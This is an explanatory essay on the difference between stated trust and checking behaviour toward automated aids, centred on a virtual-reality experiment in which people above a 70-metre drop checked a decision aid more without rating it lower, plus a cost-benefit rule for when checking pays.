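# Trust attitude and trust behaviour in automation: why risk can change how much people check without changing how much they say they trust

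## Trust as an attitude and trust as behaviour

Human factors is the field of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines. Researchers in this field study trust in automation to learn when people depend on an automated aid, when they ignore it, and whether they do either at the right moments. The aids are good but imperfect, such as an autopilot, an alarm or a program that proposes a diagnosis. Researchers use the word "trust" for both an attitude and a behaviour. Trust attitude is what a person thinks and feels about whether the aid will help them reach their goals, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Trust behaviour is what the person does that shows dependence on the aid, such as following its advice or leaving its output unchecked.

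The trust people say they have in an automated system can differ from the trust they show when they use it. Suppose a bookkeeper uses a program that reads the amounts off scanned invoices and enters them in a spreadsheet. In March she runs it on forty invoices for the office coffee fund, opens two of the scans to check the program's reading, and accepts the rest. In April she runs it on forty invoices for a tax return, where a wrong figure could bring a fine, and she opens all forty. After each job a questionnaire asks how much she trusts the program, on a scale from 1 to 7, and she answers 5 both times. Her stated trust did not change, even though her trust as measured by her checking fell sharply. An experiment that had people work at low and high altitudes in virtual reality produced a similar result.

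### Where trust sits between belief and action

Much of the field uses the definition of trust that Lee and See (2004) gave in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a piece of automation.

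Lee and See deliberately defined trust as an attitude. Earlier researchers had defined it as an expectation, a willingness to act, or the state of already depending on someone. To separate these meanings, Lee and See used a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a bookkeeper believes that her scanning program sometimes misreads smudged digits, but her attitude is that it is a pretty good tool. She intends to spot-check five scans, but the phone rings and she checks only two. In this framework, only her attitude towards the program counts as trust.

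That placement lets Lee and See claim that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. In their model, a person's intention to rely on automation depends on trust, workload, the effort of engaging it, confidence in one's own ability to do the job, and perceived risk. A person may also use the aid in an odd way to learn how it behaves. Obstacles such as a lack of time or a mistake in setting up the aid can then keep a person from acting on an intention. Correlations between trust ratings and reliance are often weak, roughly as one would expect if trust is one influence among half a dozen.

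The model can accommodate the bookkeeper's case because it includes perceived risk alongside trust, so a change in risk can alter what she does without changing her opinion of the program. It doesn't specify how much her behaviour should change, or in which direction, because the arrows in its diagram have no weights or signs. The model is therefore compatible with risk making people check more or rely more on the aid, for instance because they doubt themselves more than they doubt the machine.

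What people do with an aid also affects their trust in it, because their use determines what they learn about it. Lee and See point out that people may monitor a highly trusted aid less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. A bookkeeper who opens forty scans learns much more about the program than one who opens two, and her trust rating of 5 might rise or fall within a few tax returns.

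### Why risk is part of the concept

Vulnerability is an essential part of Lee and See's definition of trust, and the idea predates their work. The best explanation of it comes from a paper about people in firms, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. In it, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else does. Being vulnerable, they explained, means having something important to lose, so a person with nothing to lose has no need to trust.

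Mayer and colleagues then distinguished trust from risk-taking. Trust is the willingness to take a risk, and a person can be willing without acting on it. A manager may be entirely willing to hand an important account to a subordinate, but she takes no risk until she hands it over. They call that act "risk taking in relationship", and it corresponds to trust behaviour.

In Mayer and colleagues' model, people compare their trust with the risk they perceive in the situation, and go ahead only if their trust is greater. A person whose trust has not changed can therefore act differently when the risk changes. The bookkeeper's trust, for example, exceeded the perceived risk for the coffee fund but not for the tax return. Mayer and colleagues note that trust may stay constant while its consequences depend on the stakes, the balance of power and the available alternatives.

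The threshold is a rough model. Trust and risk have no common unit, so nobody can say in advance at what point one will outweigh the other, and a yes-or-no rule fits badly with someone who can choose how many scans to open. The two definitions also differ in kind. A "willingness to be vulnerable" is closer to an intention than to an attitude, and Lee and See classify it that way, so the wording of a questionnaire matters. "Is the program dependable?" measures an attitude, and the bookkeeper has no reason to change her answer between March and April. She might well give different answers for the coffee fund and the tax return if the question were "Would you let it run unchecked?", which measures an intention.

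Risk itself needs a definition. Safety engineers use a simple one: the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its severity. Say the program misreads one invoice in fifty. If a wrong figure costs €2 to put right in the coffee fund and €500 in the tax return, then the risk of leaving one invoice unchecked is

0.02 × €2 = €0.04 in March, and 0.02 × €500 = €10 in April.

The probability is the same in both months, and only the severity has changed. Severity is what someone stands to lose through an error, which people usually call the stakes.

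Mayer and colleagues define risk slightly differently. Their "perceived risk" excludes a person's beliefs about the party they are trusting, because those beliefs already count as trust and would otherwise enter the comparison twice. When engineers multiply probability by severity, the probability includes the program's error rate. The two definitions treat severity the same way, though. The size of a tax fine is a fact about the situation and gives the bookkeeper no information about the program. An experimenter who wants to change risk without giving people a reason to change their opinion of the aid therefore does better to raise the stakes than to make the aid less reliable.

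Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust may not apply to automation, because they restricted it to parties who seem to act with a will of their own. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, they say, but does not trust the weather. Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions, but reply that it embodies its designers' intentions and that people tend to attribute motives to sophisticated machines anyway. Whether or not the definition covers an invoice reader, the bookkeeper's standing opinion of it is separate from the risky act of relying on it.

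A person can also behave trustingly with hardly any trust. For example, a student might earn a flat fee for labelling two hundred photographs of birds with the help of a program that suggests the species. She thinks the program is poor and would rate it 2 out of 7. She could check its suggestions in a field guide, but each check takes a minute, nobody will correct her labels, and her pay does not depend on them. She accepts all two hundred suggestions, so an observer who counted acceptances would put her trust at 100%. Mayer and colleagues describe the same behaviour between people as cooperation without trust, which they say can occur, for example, when nothing the person cares about is at risk.

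### What the aid does and what it leaves to the person

How much a person can check, or skip checking, depends on which part of the job the machine has taken over. The usual scheme comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It names four types of automation, based on four steps in human thinking (sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting): information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. Within each type, the machine can do more or less. For decisions, the scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human.

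Experimenters often group these four types into two. Information automation gathers or analyses information and leaves the diagnosis to the person. Decision automation gives a diagnosis or recommends an action, and may also carry the action out. A phone map that colours congested roads red is information automation, because the driver still has to work out which way to go. When the map proposes a route, it is decision automation. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) point out in the textbook chapter *Automation* that an aid that recommends has to make assumptions about costs and values, explicitly or implicitly. For example, a route planner needs an assumption about how many minutes a road toll is worth, while a map that only shows congestion does not.

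A driver using the coloured map has to look at the roads to choose a route, but a driver given a recommended route can set off without checking the traffic. Because decision automation, such as the recommended route, makes looking at the raw information optional, one would expect the effect of stakes on how much people check to be clearest there.

### Names for the behaviour

Verification means checking an aid's output against other information before acting on it, as the bookkeeper does when she opens a scan. Less verification counts as more trust behaviour. Reliance, in the broad sense, means acting on an aid's output.

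In research on alarms, compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not acting while it stays silent. Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that these may be two dimensions of trust in a warning system, and he developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). A family complies with a smoke alarm by leaving the house when it goes off, and relies on it by sleeping soundly when it doesn't. A change in one need not change the other. If the alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast, the family has good reason to ignore it when it sounds but no particular reason to doubt its silence. Outside alarm research, "compliance" usually has the broader meaning of following an aid's recommendation or prompt.

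Two more terms, overreliance and complacency, describe faulty behaviour. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse of automation, meaning overreliance, from disuse, meaning neglect of an aid that could help. They attributed disuse mostly to false alarms. Strictly, overreliance means following the aid when it is wrong, so an observer can detect it only when the aid errs. Complacency means checking an aid too little because it usually works, and it can last for years even if the aid makes no mistakes.

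Complacency means checking too little, but we can't judge what is too little without knowing how much harm an error would do. Lee and See mention an argument by the psychologist Neville Moray that sparse monitoring can be the best policy once one weighs the effort of looking against the chance of a failure. Checking two scans out of forty may be sensible for a coffee fund but would be reckless for a tax return.

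High stakes do not guarantee that people check the automation. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The risk in Lee and See's model is perceived risk, and a crew that thinks a failure is almost impossible may perceive very little risk, even on a passenger ship, where the stakes are high.

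### What a single measure can hide

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, found that research on explainable AI, which tries to make AI systems understandable to their users, mixes the two meanings of trust. They cite two studies that both set out to measure trust. One counted how often people followed the machine's prediction, and the other used a survey scale. Researchers in the field disagree about whether transparency increases trust, and Scharowski and colleagues suspect this is partly because studies measure different things and call them all trust.

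They warn of two mistakes, and a designer of the invoice program could make either. She might send out a questionnaire, get high ratings, and conclude that customers will let the program run unattended. Then in tax season the customers open every scan, and the program doesn't save them the hours she promised. Or she might run a trial on dummy invoices, where nobody loses anything if a figure is wrong, and see the testers accept everything without checking. She would conclude that they trust the program, when they may be in the position of the student with the birds. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, add that behaviour which looks trusting can come from time pressure or from going along with the group.

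The second mistake seems more dangerous when the designer relies on people to catch the machine's errors. Some testers may skip the scans because dummy invoices don't matter, and others because they think the program cannot fail. Both groups will look the same in the log, but the first will probably start checking once the money is real, while the second may not.

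## An experiment with the same trust and different checking

Researchers can't put people in real danger to see how they use an automated aid when a mistake could hurt them, so Hoesterey and Onnasch, at the Humboldt University in Berlin, used virtual reality. In their experiment, published in October 2022, people wearing a headset did the same job with the same aid at two heights, half a metre and 70 metres above the ground. They gave the aid much the same trust ratings at both heights, but those whose aid provided a finished diagnosis checked it more when they were high up.

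### One trial on the ramp

The participant plays a technician on another planet, at a transmitter where oval "information clouds" travel through tall transparent masts. The clouds often freeze. When one does, the technician rides to it in a capsule about the size of a small lift, walks out along a ramp and resets the cloud by hand. Participants take actual steps across the laboratory floor while the headset shows them the ramp and whatever lies beneath it.

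Before stepping out, the technician has to work out which of seven conditions the atmosphere is in. Six of them damage the ramp unless she coats it with the right alloy, which is different for each condition. A control panel lets her open four readings: atmospheric electricity, temperature, cosmic radiation and pH. Each is either normal or out of range, and a key on the panel shows which pattern belongs to which condition. If all four are normal, she can go straight out. If one or two are out of range, she looks up the condition, mixes the matching alloy from a set of four liquids and applies it.

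If she picks the wrong alloy, or uses none when she needs one, the ramp starts to crack as she walks on it, and she sees and hears warnings. She can still hurry back to the capsule. If she is too slow, the ramp breaks and she falls for a second and a half before the picture turns white, so she doesn't experience hitting the ground 70 metres below.

Throughout the trial, a voice calls out a number every 10 to 20 seconds. A quarter of the time it is the technician's own number, and she has to press a trigger as fast as she can. She therefore has to divide her attention between checking the readings and listening for her number.

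The readings, the alloys and the aid work the same way at both heights. Only the severity of a fall changes, just as an error became more serious when the bookkeeper moved from the coffee fund to the tax return. Hoesterey and Onnasch had shown in an earlier validation study that the virtual height makes people feel at risk.

### Two aids that were never wrong

One group of participants worked with information automation and the other with decision automation. Both groups knew their aid as the "atmospheric testing system".

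The information aid reported whether anything was wrong with the atmosphere and, if so, whether the cause was chemical or energetic. That cut the six harmful conditions down to three. The technician still needed two readings to find out which of the three it was, because each reading had only two possible results.

The decision aid went further by naming the exact condition, highlighting it on the panel, and showing which liquids to mix. A technician with this aid could make the right alloy without opening any readings. To confirm the diagnosis properly, she needed two readings, the same number as someone with the information aid.

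Both aids were right every time, but the experimenters did not reveal this. They told participants that the system was very reliable and that, for their own safety, they should always verify its diagnosis. During training, participants had also learned to do the job without an aid by practising it in plain white surroundings that gave little sense of height.

The analysis covered 65 people, 31 with the information aid and 34 with the decision aid. Each person used only one aid but worked at both heights. They completed eight blocks of four trials, alternating between low and high, for a total of sixteen trials at each height. In both groups, the experimenters balanced the number of people who started low with the number who started high. Participants received €15 or course credit however well they performed, so a mistake led to a virtual fall but didn't reduce their payment.

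### Measuring trust and checking

Hoesterey and Onnasch measured trust attitude in two ways. One was a German translation of the Scale of Trust in Automated Systems, a standard questionnaire with eleven items and a total score between 11 and 77. Participants filled it in twice, after their first block at each height. The other was a single question about how much they trusted the aid, from 0 to 100%, which they answered after the first and last blocks at each height.

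The main measure of trust behaviour was information sampling, the percentage of necessary readings that a person opened, with a low score counting as high trust behaviour. When something was wrong with the atmosphere, a conclusive check required two particular readings, so a technician who opened only one of them scored 50%. When nothing was wrong, a conclusive check required all four readings.

They also measured decision time, from the start of the trial until the technician began to mix an alloy or extended the ramp. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust measures, a fast response implies trust, and a slow one suggests that the person wants to evaluate the advice before complying. Time is the cruder measure here, because someone above a 70-metre drop might hesitate for reasons unrelated to the aid.

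To check that the height had worked as intended, the experimenters asked participants to rate on a six-point scale whether "walking over the ramp felt risky". Participants also completed a longer questionnaire about risk after their last block at each height.

### What changed with height

The analysis uses F tests, where F compares the difference between conditions with the variation expected from chance. If height has no effect, F tends to be around 1. With two conditions and this many people, F has to reach about 4 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

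| Measure | When taken | Effect of height |
|---|---|---|
| Felt risk, single item | After the first and last block at each height | F = 64.62, higher at 70 m |
| Felt risk, questionnaire | After the last block at each height | F = 24.61, higher at 70 m |
| Trust attitude, questionnaire | After the first block at each height | F below 1 |
| Trust attitude, single item | After the first and last block at each height | F below 1 |
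| Information sampling | Every trial | F = 7.32, more at 70 m |
| Decision time | Every trial | F = 4.24, longer at 70 m |

The manipulation check leaves little doubt that people noticed the height. They also got used to it, as felt risk declined between the first and last blocks. The decline was mostly at 70 metres, perhaps because ratings at half a metre were already too low to fall much further.

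Neither measure of trust attitude showed an effect of height, though trust ratings did vary with other factors. On the single item, they rose over the session in both groups (F = 47.39), as one would expect with an aid that was always right. On the questionnaire, the decision group reported less trust than the information group early on (F = 9.18), but by the end the two groups' ratings on the single item were about equally high. Hoesterey and Onnasch had not expected the early gap. They suggest that because participants had just learned to make the diagnosis themselves, those with the decision aid felt it was taking over their job and saw themselves as its supervisors, while those with the information aid saw it as a useful tool.

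Height affected checking mainly in the decision group. The interaction between height and type of aid, which tests whether height affected the two groups differently, was significant for information sampling (F = 4.17). The published F values give a rough estimate of each group's change. The square root of 7.32, about 2.7, represents the average of the two changes, and the square root of 4.17, about 2.0, represents half the difference between them. The change is then 2.7 + 2.0 = 4.7 for the decision group and 2.7 − 2.0 = 0.7 for the information group, so height raised checking about seven times as much in the decision group.

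The reason is that the information group had less choice about checking. When there was an anomaly, they had to open two readings to learn which alloy to mix, whether they were half a metre up or 70 metres up. If they skipped one, they were guessing. The decision group could skip both without having to guess, so how much they checked was up to them. The information group did have some choice on trials where the aid reported that nothing was wrong, since they could believe it and walk out. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to make much of the decision group reporting less trust at first yet checking less than the information group.

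Decision times followed the same pattern. The decision group took longer at height, but the interaction just missed significance (F = 3.98, p = .051). The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. For information sampling, the interaction's p-value works out at about .045. The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out in *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) that there is no stable difference between two such values, so it makes sense to treat both interactions as moderate evidence.

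Trial times give some evidence that height did more than simply slow people down. An average trial, including the walk, took the decision group 38.7 seconds near the ground and 42.6 seconds at height. The information group's average rose from 54.2 to 55.9 seconds. Fear alone should have slowed both groups about equally, but the decision group slowed by more than twice as much. The difference between the two slowdowns was not significant for whole trials, however, so the sampling data are better evidence that people were checking more. There was also no sign that height distracted people from the second task, but both groups responded correctly more than 95% of the time, so the task was perhaps too easy to show any distraction.

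The extra checking did not detectably improve the diagnoses. It could hardly have done so with the decision aid, because the aid's advice was always correct.

### How checking changed over the session

The decision group checked less as the experiment went on, while the information group's checking stayed level. The decline was clear in the later blocks at half a metre above the ground but not at 70 metres, and the three-way interaction between height, type of aid and block was significant (F = 5.35).

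Hoesterey and Onnasch reverse this result in one sentence of their discussion, where they write that the decision group considerably reduced its "trust behavior" during the experiment. The group reduced its information sampling, which means its trust behaviour increased. The rest of the paragraph makes sense only with an increase, so this looks like a slip of wording.

Over time, attitude and behaviour changed together in the decision group, as people rated the aid more highly and checked it less. Height changed how much people checked the aid but not how highly they rated it. This makes sense because each correct diagnosis was a little more evidence that the aid was good, while the drop below the ramp, like the size of the tax fine, was not evidence about the aid.

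### The gap that remained at 70 metres

Hoesterey and Onnasch registered the study and tested five hypotheses. The fifth was that at 70 metres the decision group would check just as much as the information group. Near the ground, the decision group checked much less, by 0.94 standard deviations. The gap narrowed to 0.69 at 70 metres, as predicted, but it was still statistically significant, so the fifth hypothesis failed. The gap in decision time also shrank, from 1.01 to 0.78 standard deviations.

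They conclude from this that risk weakens the tendency of decision automation to make people check less, but does not remove it. They add that laboratory studies without risk may have overestimated how much harm decision automation does in real workplaces, and that it is important for performance to have consequences if trust is to show in laboratory behaviour at all. They suggest that where an error could be catastrophic and a second check is essential, the aid should not let people skip it.

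They also describe the remaining gap as "inappropriate trust behavior". That is fair, since participants had been told always to verify. The people who skipped checks still did rather well, because they saved several seconds a trial and the aid never failed, though they could not have known in advance that it wouldn't.

The researchers also worry that the buffer will wear off as people get used to a risk. Felt risk at 70 metres declined during the session, which is some reason for concern, but checking there held up much better than checking near the ground. With only sixteen trials at each height, it is hard to say what would happen to someone who works high up every day, so the researchers propose testing the same people over several sessions.

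### Whether trust really stayed the same

In the German summary of his dissertation, Hösterey (the same researcher, with the German spelling of his name) says that reported trust remained unchanged. The data support only the weaker claim that the experiment did not detect a change.

A conventional p-value can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it (Halsey, 2025, *Saying 'no' with confidence*). A real effect can fail to reach significance because the sample is too small. Hoesterey and Onnasch had calculated that 62 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They could easily have missed a small drop in trust at height, and would have had a one-in-five chance of missing even a medium one.

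In the Neyman-Pearson approach to statistical testing, researchers may act as if there were no effect when a well-powered study fails to find one. But as *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* explains, they do so knowing that they may be wrong in any single case. They may also do so only for effects that the study was large enough to find.

How large a drop in trust could the experiment have missed? An F below 1 means that the average difference in trust between the heights was smaller than its own standard error. With 65 people, the standard error is about 0.12 of a standard deviation, measured on how much individuals' ratings changed between heights. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. If F was only just below 1, the true drop in trust could therefore have been as large as

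0.12 + 2 × 0.12 ≈ 0.37 standard deviations.

The average effect of height on information sampling, converted to the same units, was about 0.34. The published analysis reports only "F < 1", so it is unclear whether the data rule out an effect on trust as large as this effect on checking. They do if F was well below 1, say under 0.5, but not in the worst case, where F was just under 1.

An equivalence test, which Lakens (2017) explains for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*, would have been a better way to show that trust was practically the same. The researcher first decides on the smallest difference that would matter, which might be 5 points for the trust question from 0 to 100%. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject a fall in trust of 5 points or more and one to reject a rise of 5 points or more. If both succeed, any remaining difference is too small to matter. Hoesterey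 and Onnasch needed a test of this kind for their third hypothesis, that trust would not differ between the heights, but they used ordinary analyses of variance.

A second gap in the argument is that height's significant effect on checking and non-significant effect on trust don't show that it affected checking more than trust. Gelman gave the general warning in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (2005): the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may itself not be significant. In *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, he used the example of two identical experiments, one with a p-value of .2, which most people would ignore, and the other with .005, which looks like very strong evidence. The results lie 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero, a gap of 1.53. Because both results are uncertain, the gap has to be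 divided by the square root of 2, which leaves about 1.1 standard errors, a difference that chance often produces.

The experimenters compared the two groups directly by testing the interaction between height and aid, but they did not directly compare the changes in trust and checking. They could have done so by putting both measures on a common scale, calculating how much each person changed on each, and testing whether the changes differed.

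The published numbers allow a rough guess at the outcome. In the decision group, information sampling increased at height by about 3.4 standard errors. If the group's trust did not change, and if changes in trust and checking were unrelated across people, the gap between the two effects would be 3.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.4 standard errors, which is significant. If trust fell by one standard error, the gap would be about 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. A real difference between the two effects seems more likely than not, but the paper does not establish it.

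The trust measures could clearly detect change, because one picked up the rise over the session and the other picked up the early difference between the groups. This supports the conclusion that trust stayed the same. However, participants filled in the full questionnaire after only four trials at each height, and the difference in checking grew later, so for the later blocks that conclusion depends on a single question. Participants also knew they were rating the same aid twice, often within a few minutes, and some may have repeated an earlier answer to be consistent.

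Some of the extra checking may also have been obedience to instructions. The experimenters had told people to check "for their own safety", and that advice must have felt more pressing at 70 metres than at half a metre. Risk would still be affecting behaviour without requiring a change in trust, but the effect might be smaller in a workplace where nobody has just told people to check everything.

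### Three people who never checked, and an aid that never failed

Of the 82 people who came to the laboratory, 17 were left out of the analysis. Five had technical trouble with the headset, seven could not do the task well enough after training, one met the criterion for a diagnosis of fear of heights, and one stopped after first seeing the drop. The other three completed the experiment but never checked the aid's advice. Hoesterey and Onnasch removed them as outliers because the average participant opened 68% of the necessary readings.

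Excluding the three was understandable, since they had ignored an explicit instruction. But they also showed the most trust behaviour of anyone in the study, and researchers in this field worry about operators who never check. All three probably had the decision aid, because someone with the information aid who opened no readings would have had to guess for most of the experiment. Height made no difference to them, as they checked nothing at either level. Putting them back into the decision group and reworking the published figures lowers the F for the interaction between height and aid from 4.17 to roughly 3.7, a little short of significance. The overall effect of height on checking remains clearly significant. The claim that people check more when a fall would be worse is therefore better supported than the claim that the effect depends on the type of aid, although the design of the task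 gives good reason to believe that too.

Because the aid was always right, the experiment could not measure overreliance. Nobody in the decision group fell because they had believed the aid. Hoesterey and Onnasch expect that an error after a long run of correct diagnoses would make trust collapse and felt risk jump, and they recommend that future studies include aid errors.

A driving experiment suggests what might happen. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people used a simulated self-driving car that let them watch videos on a tablet. On some drives, the car failed and swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust ratings fell by about a third after the failure, then recovered as the car drove properly again. Drivers watched the road more closely when the car failed but soon relaxed again.

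In the same experiment, trust fell under high risk even without a failure of that kind, which seems at first to contradict the result from the ramp. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 5.72 in a low-risk drive and 3.77 in a high-risk one. Behaviour changed in the same direction. In the high-risk drive, drivers looked at the video 27% of the time, compared with 42% in the low-risk drive, and took over the controls 3.3 times, compared with 1.3.

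But Ebinger and colleagues changed several things at once to make the drive risky. They added heavy rain and poor visibility, told participants that half of their pay depended on how well the drive went, and had the car swerve slightly towards the lane marking four times. Swerving gives a driver good reason to trust the car less, whatever the stakes. In the risk formula, the swerves raised the apparent probability of an accident, while the height of the ramp changed only the severity. The high-risk drive also always came second. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this should have worked against their result, since trust usually grows with use. That seems right, but it does not separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of seeing the car swerve.

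## Why checking can rise while trust stays the same

Someone deciding whether to check an aid's output can compare the effort of checking with the loss she should expect if she doesn't. The expected loss depends on both the stakes and how reliable she thinks the aid is. When the stakes rise, checking can become worth the effort even if she trusts the aid as much as before.

### Weighing a check against a loss

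Suppose the owner of a mail-order shop uses a program that reads handwritten order forms and prints address labels. She believes it gets 95% of the labels right. Comparing a label with its order form costs her €1 worth of time and always reveals a mistake if there is one. If she posts a parcel to the wrong address, she never gets it back. Today she is sending out a T-shirt worth €10 and a camera worth €100. If she doesn't check the labels, her expected losses are

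0.05 × €10 = €0.50 for the T-shirt, and 0.05 × €100 = €5 for the camera.

Checking a label costs €1. The expected loss from skipping the check is €0.50 for the T-shirt and €5 for the camera, so she checks only the camera's label. Her opinion of the program is the same for both parcels.

To put this generally, let p be the chance, in the person's own opinion, that the aid is right (this p has nothing to do with p-values). Let L be the loss from an uncaught error, c the cost of a check, and q the chance that a check exposes an error if there is one. A check prevents the loss only if the aid is wrong and the check exposes the error, so checking pays when

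q(1 − p)L > c.

In the shop q is 1, and rearranging the inequality gives the level of confidence above which checking stops being worthwhile:

p* = 1 − c/L.

This threshold is 0.90 for the T-shirt and 0.99 for the camera. The owner's p of 0.95 lies between them, so she checks the camera's label but not the T-shirt's. A loss of trust could also make her check the T-shirt's label, but only if she came to believe that the program made mistakes more than twice as often as she now thinks.

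If a check catches only a fraction q of errors, the threshold becomes 1 − c/(qL). For example, the camera's threshold falls to 0.98 when a quick glance catches only half of the wrong labels. If looking longer exposes hardly any errors, she may have no reason to look even when the stakes are high.

### Earlier versions of the rule

Factories face the same choice when they receive parts from a supplier. The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed an "all-or-none rule" for them in *Out of the Crisis*. As SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* explains, the factory should inspect every part if the fraction of defective parts is greater than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a finished product with a bad part in it, and no parts otherwise. This is the inequality above with q set to 1.

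Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, calculated how long someone in charge of a process should wait between looks to get the best result. People don't follow such calculations exactly. An experiment described in *Supervisory sampling and control* penalized both looking and inaccuracy, and participants tended to avoid long intervals between looks even when the best strategy called for them.

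An all-or-none rule also fits badly with people who check some things and skip others, as many did on the ramp. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) offers a more gradual rule for people who review AI drafts. The longer they look, the more likely they are to find an error, but each extra minute helps less than the one before. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair. Say a reviewer thinks 5% of the drafts contain an error. By Lijo's formula, she shouldn't check at all if an uncaught error would waste 100 minutes. She should check for about 9 minutes if it would waste ten hours, and for about 20 minutes if it would waste a hundred hours, even though her opinion of the AI is the same in all three cases.

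Lijo also points out that a person may check very little either because they overrate the AI or because they have little to lose, and suggests varying the stakes to find out which. Lijo's own test instead varied what AI reviewers believed about the error rate. When Lijo told a reviewer that the drafts had a tenth of their real error rate, it checked far fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the real rate. This result fits the formula but is not evidence about people.

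For an AI agent that carries out a task in many steps, L also depends on when the person checks, because an early mistake can spoil the steps that follow. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) used this to calculate when an agent should stop and ask its user to confirm its work, counting only the time involved. In a test with 48 people, these intermediate checks cut the time to complete a task by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. Checking every step would have been too much, and one participant in an earlier part of the research said they would rather do the task themselves.

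### The rule applied to the ramp

The ramp experiment did not measure L or c, so the inequality can only illustrate what may have happened there. It does help explain several results.

People with information automation checked about the same amount at every height. If they opened no readings, their guess would be wrong two times out of three, so opening the readings was worthwhile as long as a mistake was more than one and a half times as bad as the effort of opening them. That was probably true even half a metre above the ground. With the decision aid, the expected loss from skipping the readings was small, so whether checking was worth the effort could depend on the height.

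The inequality may also explain why people with the decision aid checked less over time near the ground but not at 70 metres. Each correct diagnosis gives them a reason to raise p. Someone who starts with no idea how reliable an aid is can estimate p with a formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes and no failures. By this formula, the shop owner would stop checking T-shirts after nine correct labels, when p reaches 0.91. After 32, the number of trials each person completed on the ramp, p would be 0.97 and she would still be checking cameras. She would stop checking those after 99.

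These figures are only suggestive, because the participants had heard that their aid was very reliable and so probably started with a higher p. A cautious person might also want a longer record. By a standard calculation that Lijo uses, they would need to see 29 labels without a mistake for T-shirts, and 299 for cameras, to be 95% confident that the program is good enough to leave unchecked.

As people get used to danger, a fall starts to feel less terrible and L goes down. This may not change what they do for a long time. With p at 0.95 and c at 1, checking is worthwhile as long as L is above 20, so L could drop from 100 to 30 and the person would still check. This may be why felt risk at 70 metres declined during the session while checking held up. People who work at height every day may still stop checking, because p may rise as L falls, and at a p of 0.98 checking is worthwhile only if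 L is above 50.

### Evidence that people weigh the costs

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice. They had people find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong, and varied how much effort the task took and what people stood to gain from a right answer. People might also follow an aid out of habit, or because thinking is tiring, without weighing effort against gain at all.

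In the experiment on gains, 114 people solved difficult mazes for a bonus of $0.01 per correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the bonus was $0.50.

In difficult mazes, people also accepted fewer wrong answers if the AI highlighted its proposed path, because following a path to check it is much easier than finding one. In one version, the highlighting changed colour wherever the path went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

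These results support the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. But Vasconcelos and colleagues did not measure trust, so the larger bonus may have changed people's opinion of the AI as well as their effort. They also warn that their results may not apply to high-stakes work, where people face a loss rather than a missed bonus. The ramp experiment measured trust and simulated a serious loss, but its aid, unlike the AI in their study, never made a mistake that checking could catch.

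### Fear, instructions and accountability

People may also have checked more at 70 metres because they were frightened. Fear might even make them open readings they don't need, which would gain them nothing under the cost rule. But the two groups slowed down by different amounts, and checking held up while felt risk declined. Both findings count somewhat against fear as the whole explanation.

A better test would be to keep the height but make the ramp unbreakable, and to tell participants so. If fear is responsible, they should still check more at 70 metres. If they are weighing the consequences of a wrong diagnosis, height should make no difference, because one can no longer cause a fall. But the two explanations may overlap, since fear may be how people sense that L is large.

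People may have checked more at 70 metres because the instruction to verify felt more pressing there. Researchers could also test this by giving the instruction to only half of the participants. If the extra checking at height depends on the instruction, it should disappear among those who don't receive it, whereas the cost rule implies that it would remain.

In workplaces, people may check because they expect to answer for what they did. The bookkeeper might open all forty scans for the tax return, barely looking at them, so that she can say she checked if an inspector asks how she arrived at the figures. Accountability should increase checking whenever someone will review the procedure, even if a mistake would do no harm. It is unlikely to explain the ramp results, because the experimenters recorded everything at both heights. Outside the laboratory it is harder to rule out, because high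 stakes and close scrutiny usually occur together.

### Workload and self-confidence

A higher workload can make people check automation less, because each check takes time away from their other tasks. Patton's doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), describes two experiments that fit this idea. In one, by Zhang and Yang, people spent less time looking at an automated task as their workload rose, though their trust did not change. In the other, by Karpinsky and colleagues, people looked less even though their trust fell. Lower trust should have made them look more, so something else, presumably the demands of their other work, must have outweighed its effect.

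Workload could hardly explain the extra checking at 70 metres, though. If height used up people's attention, they should have checked less.

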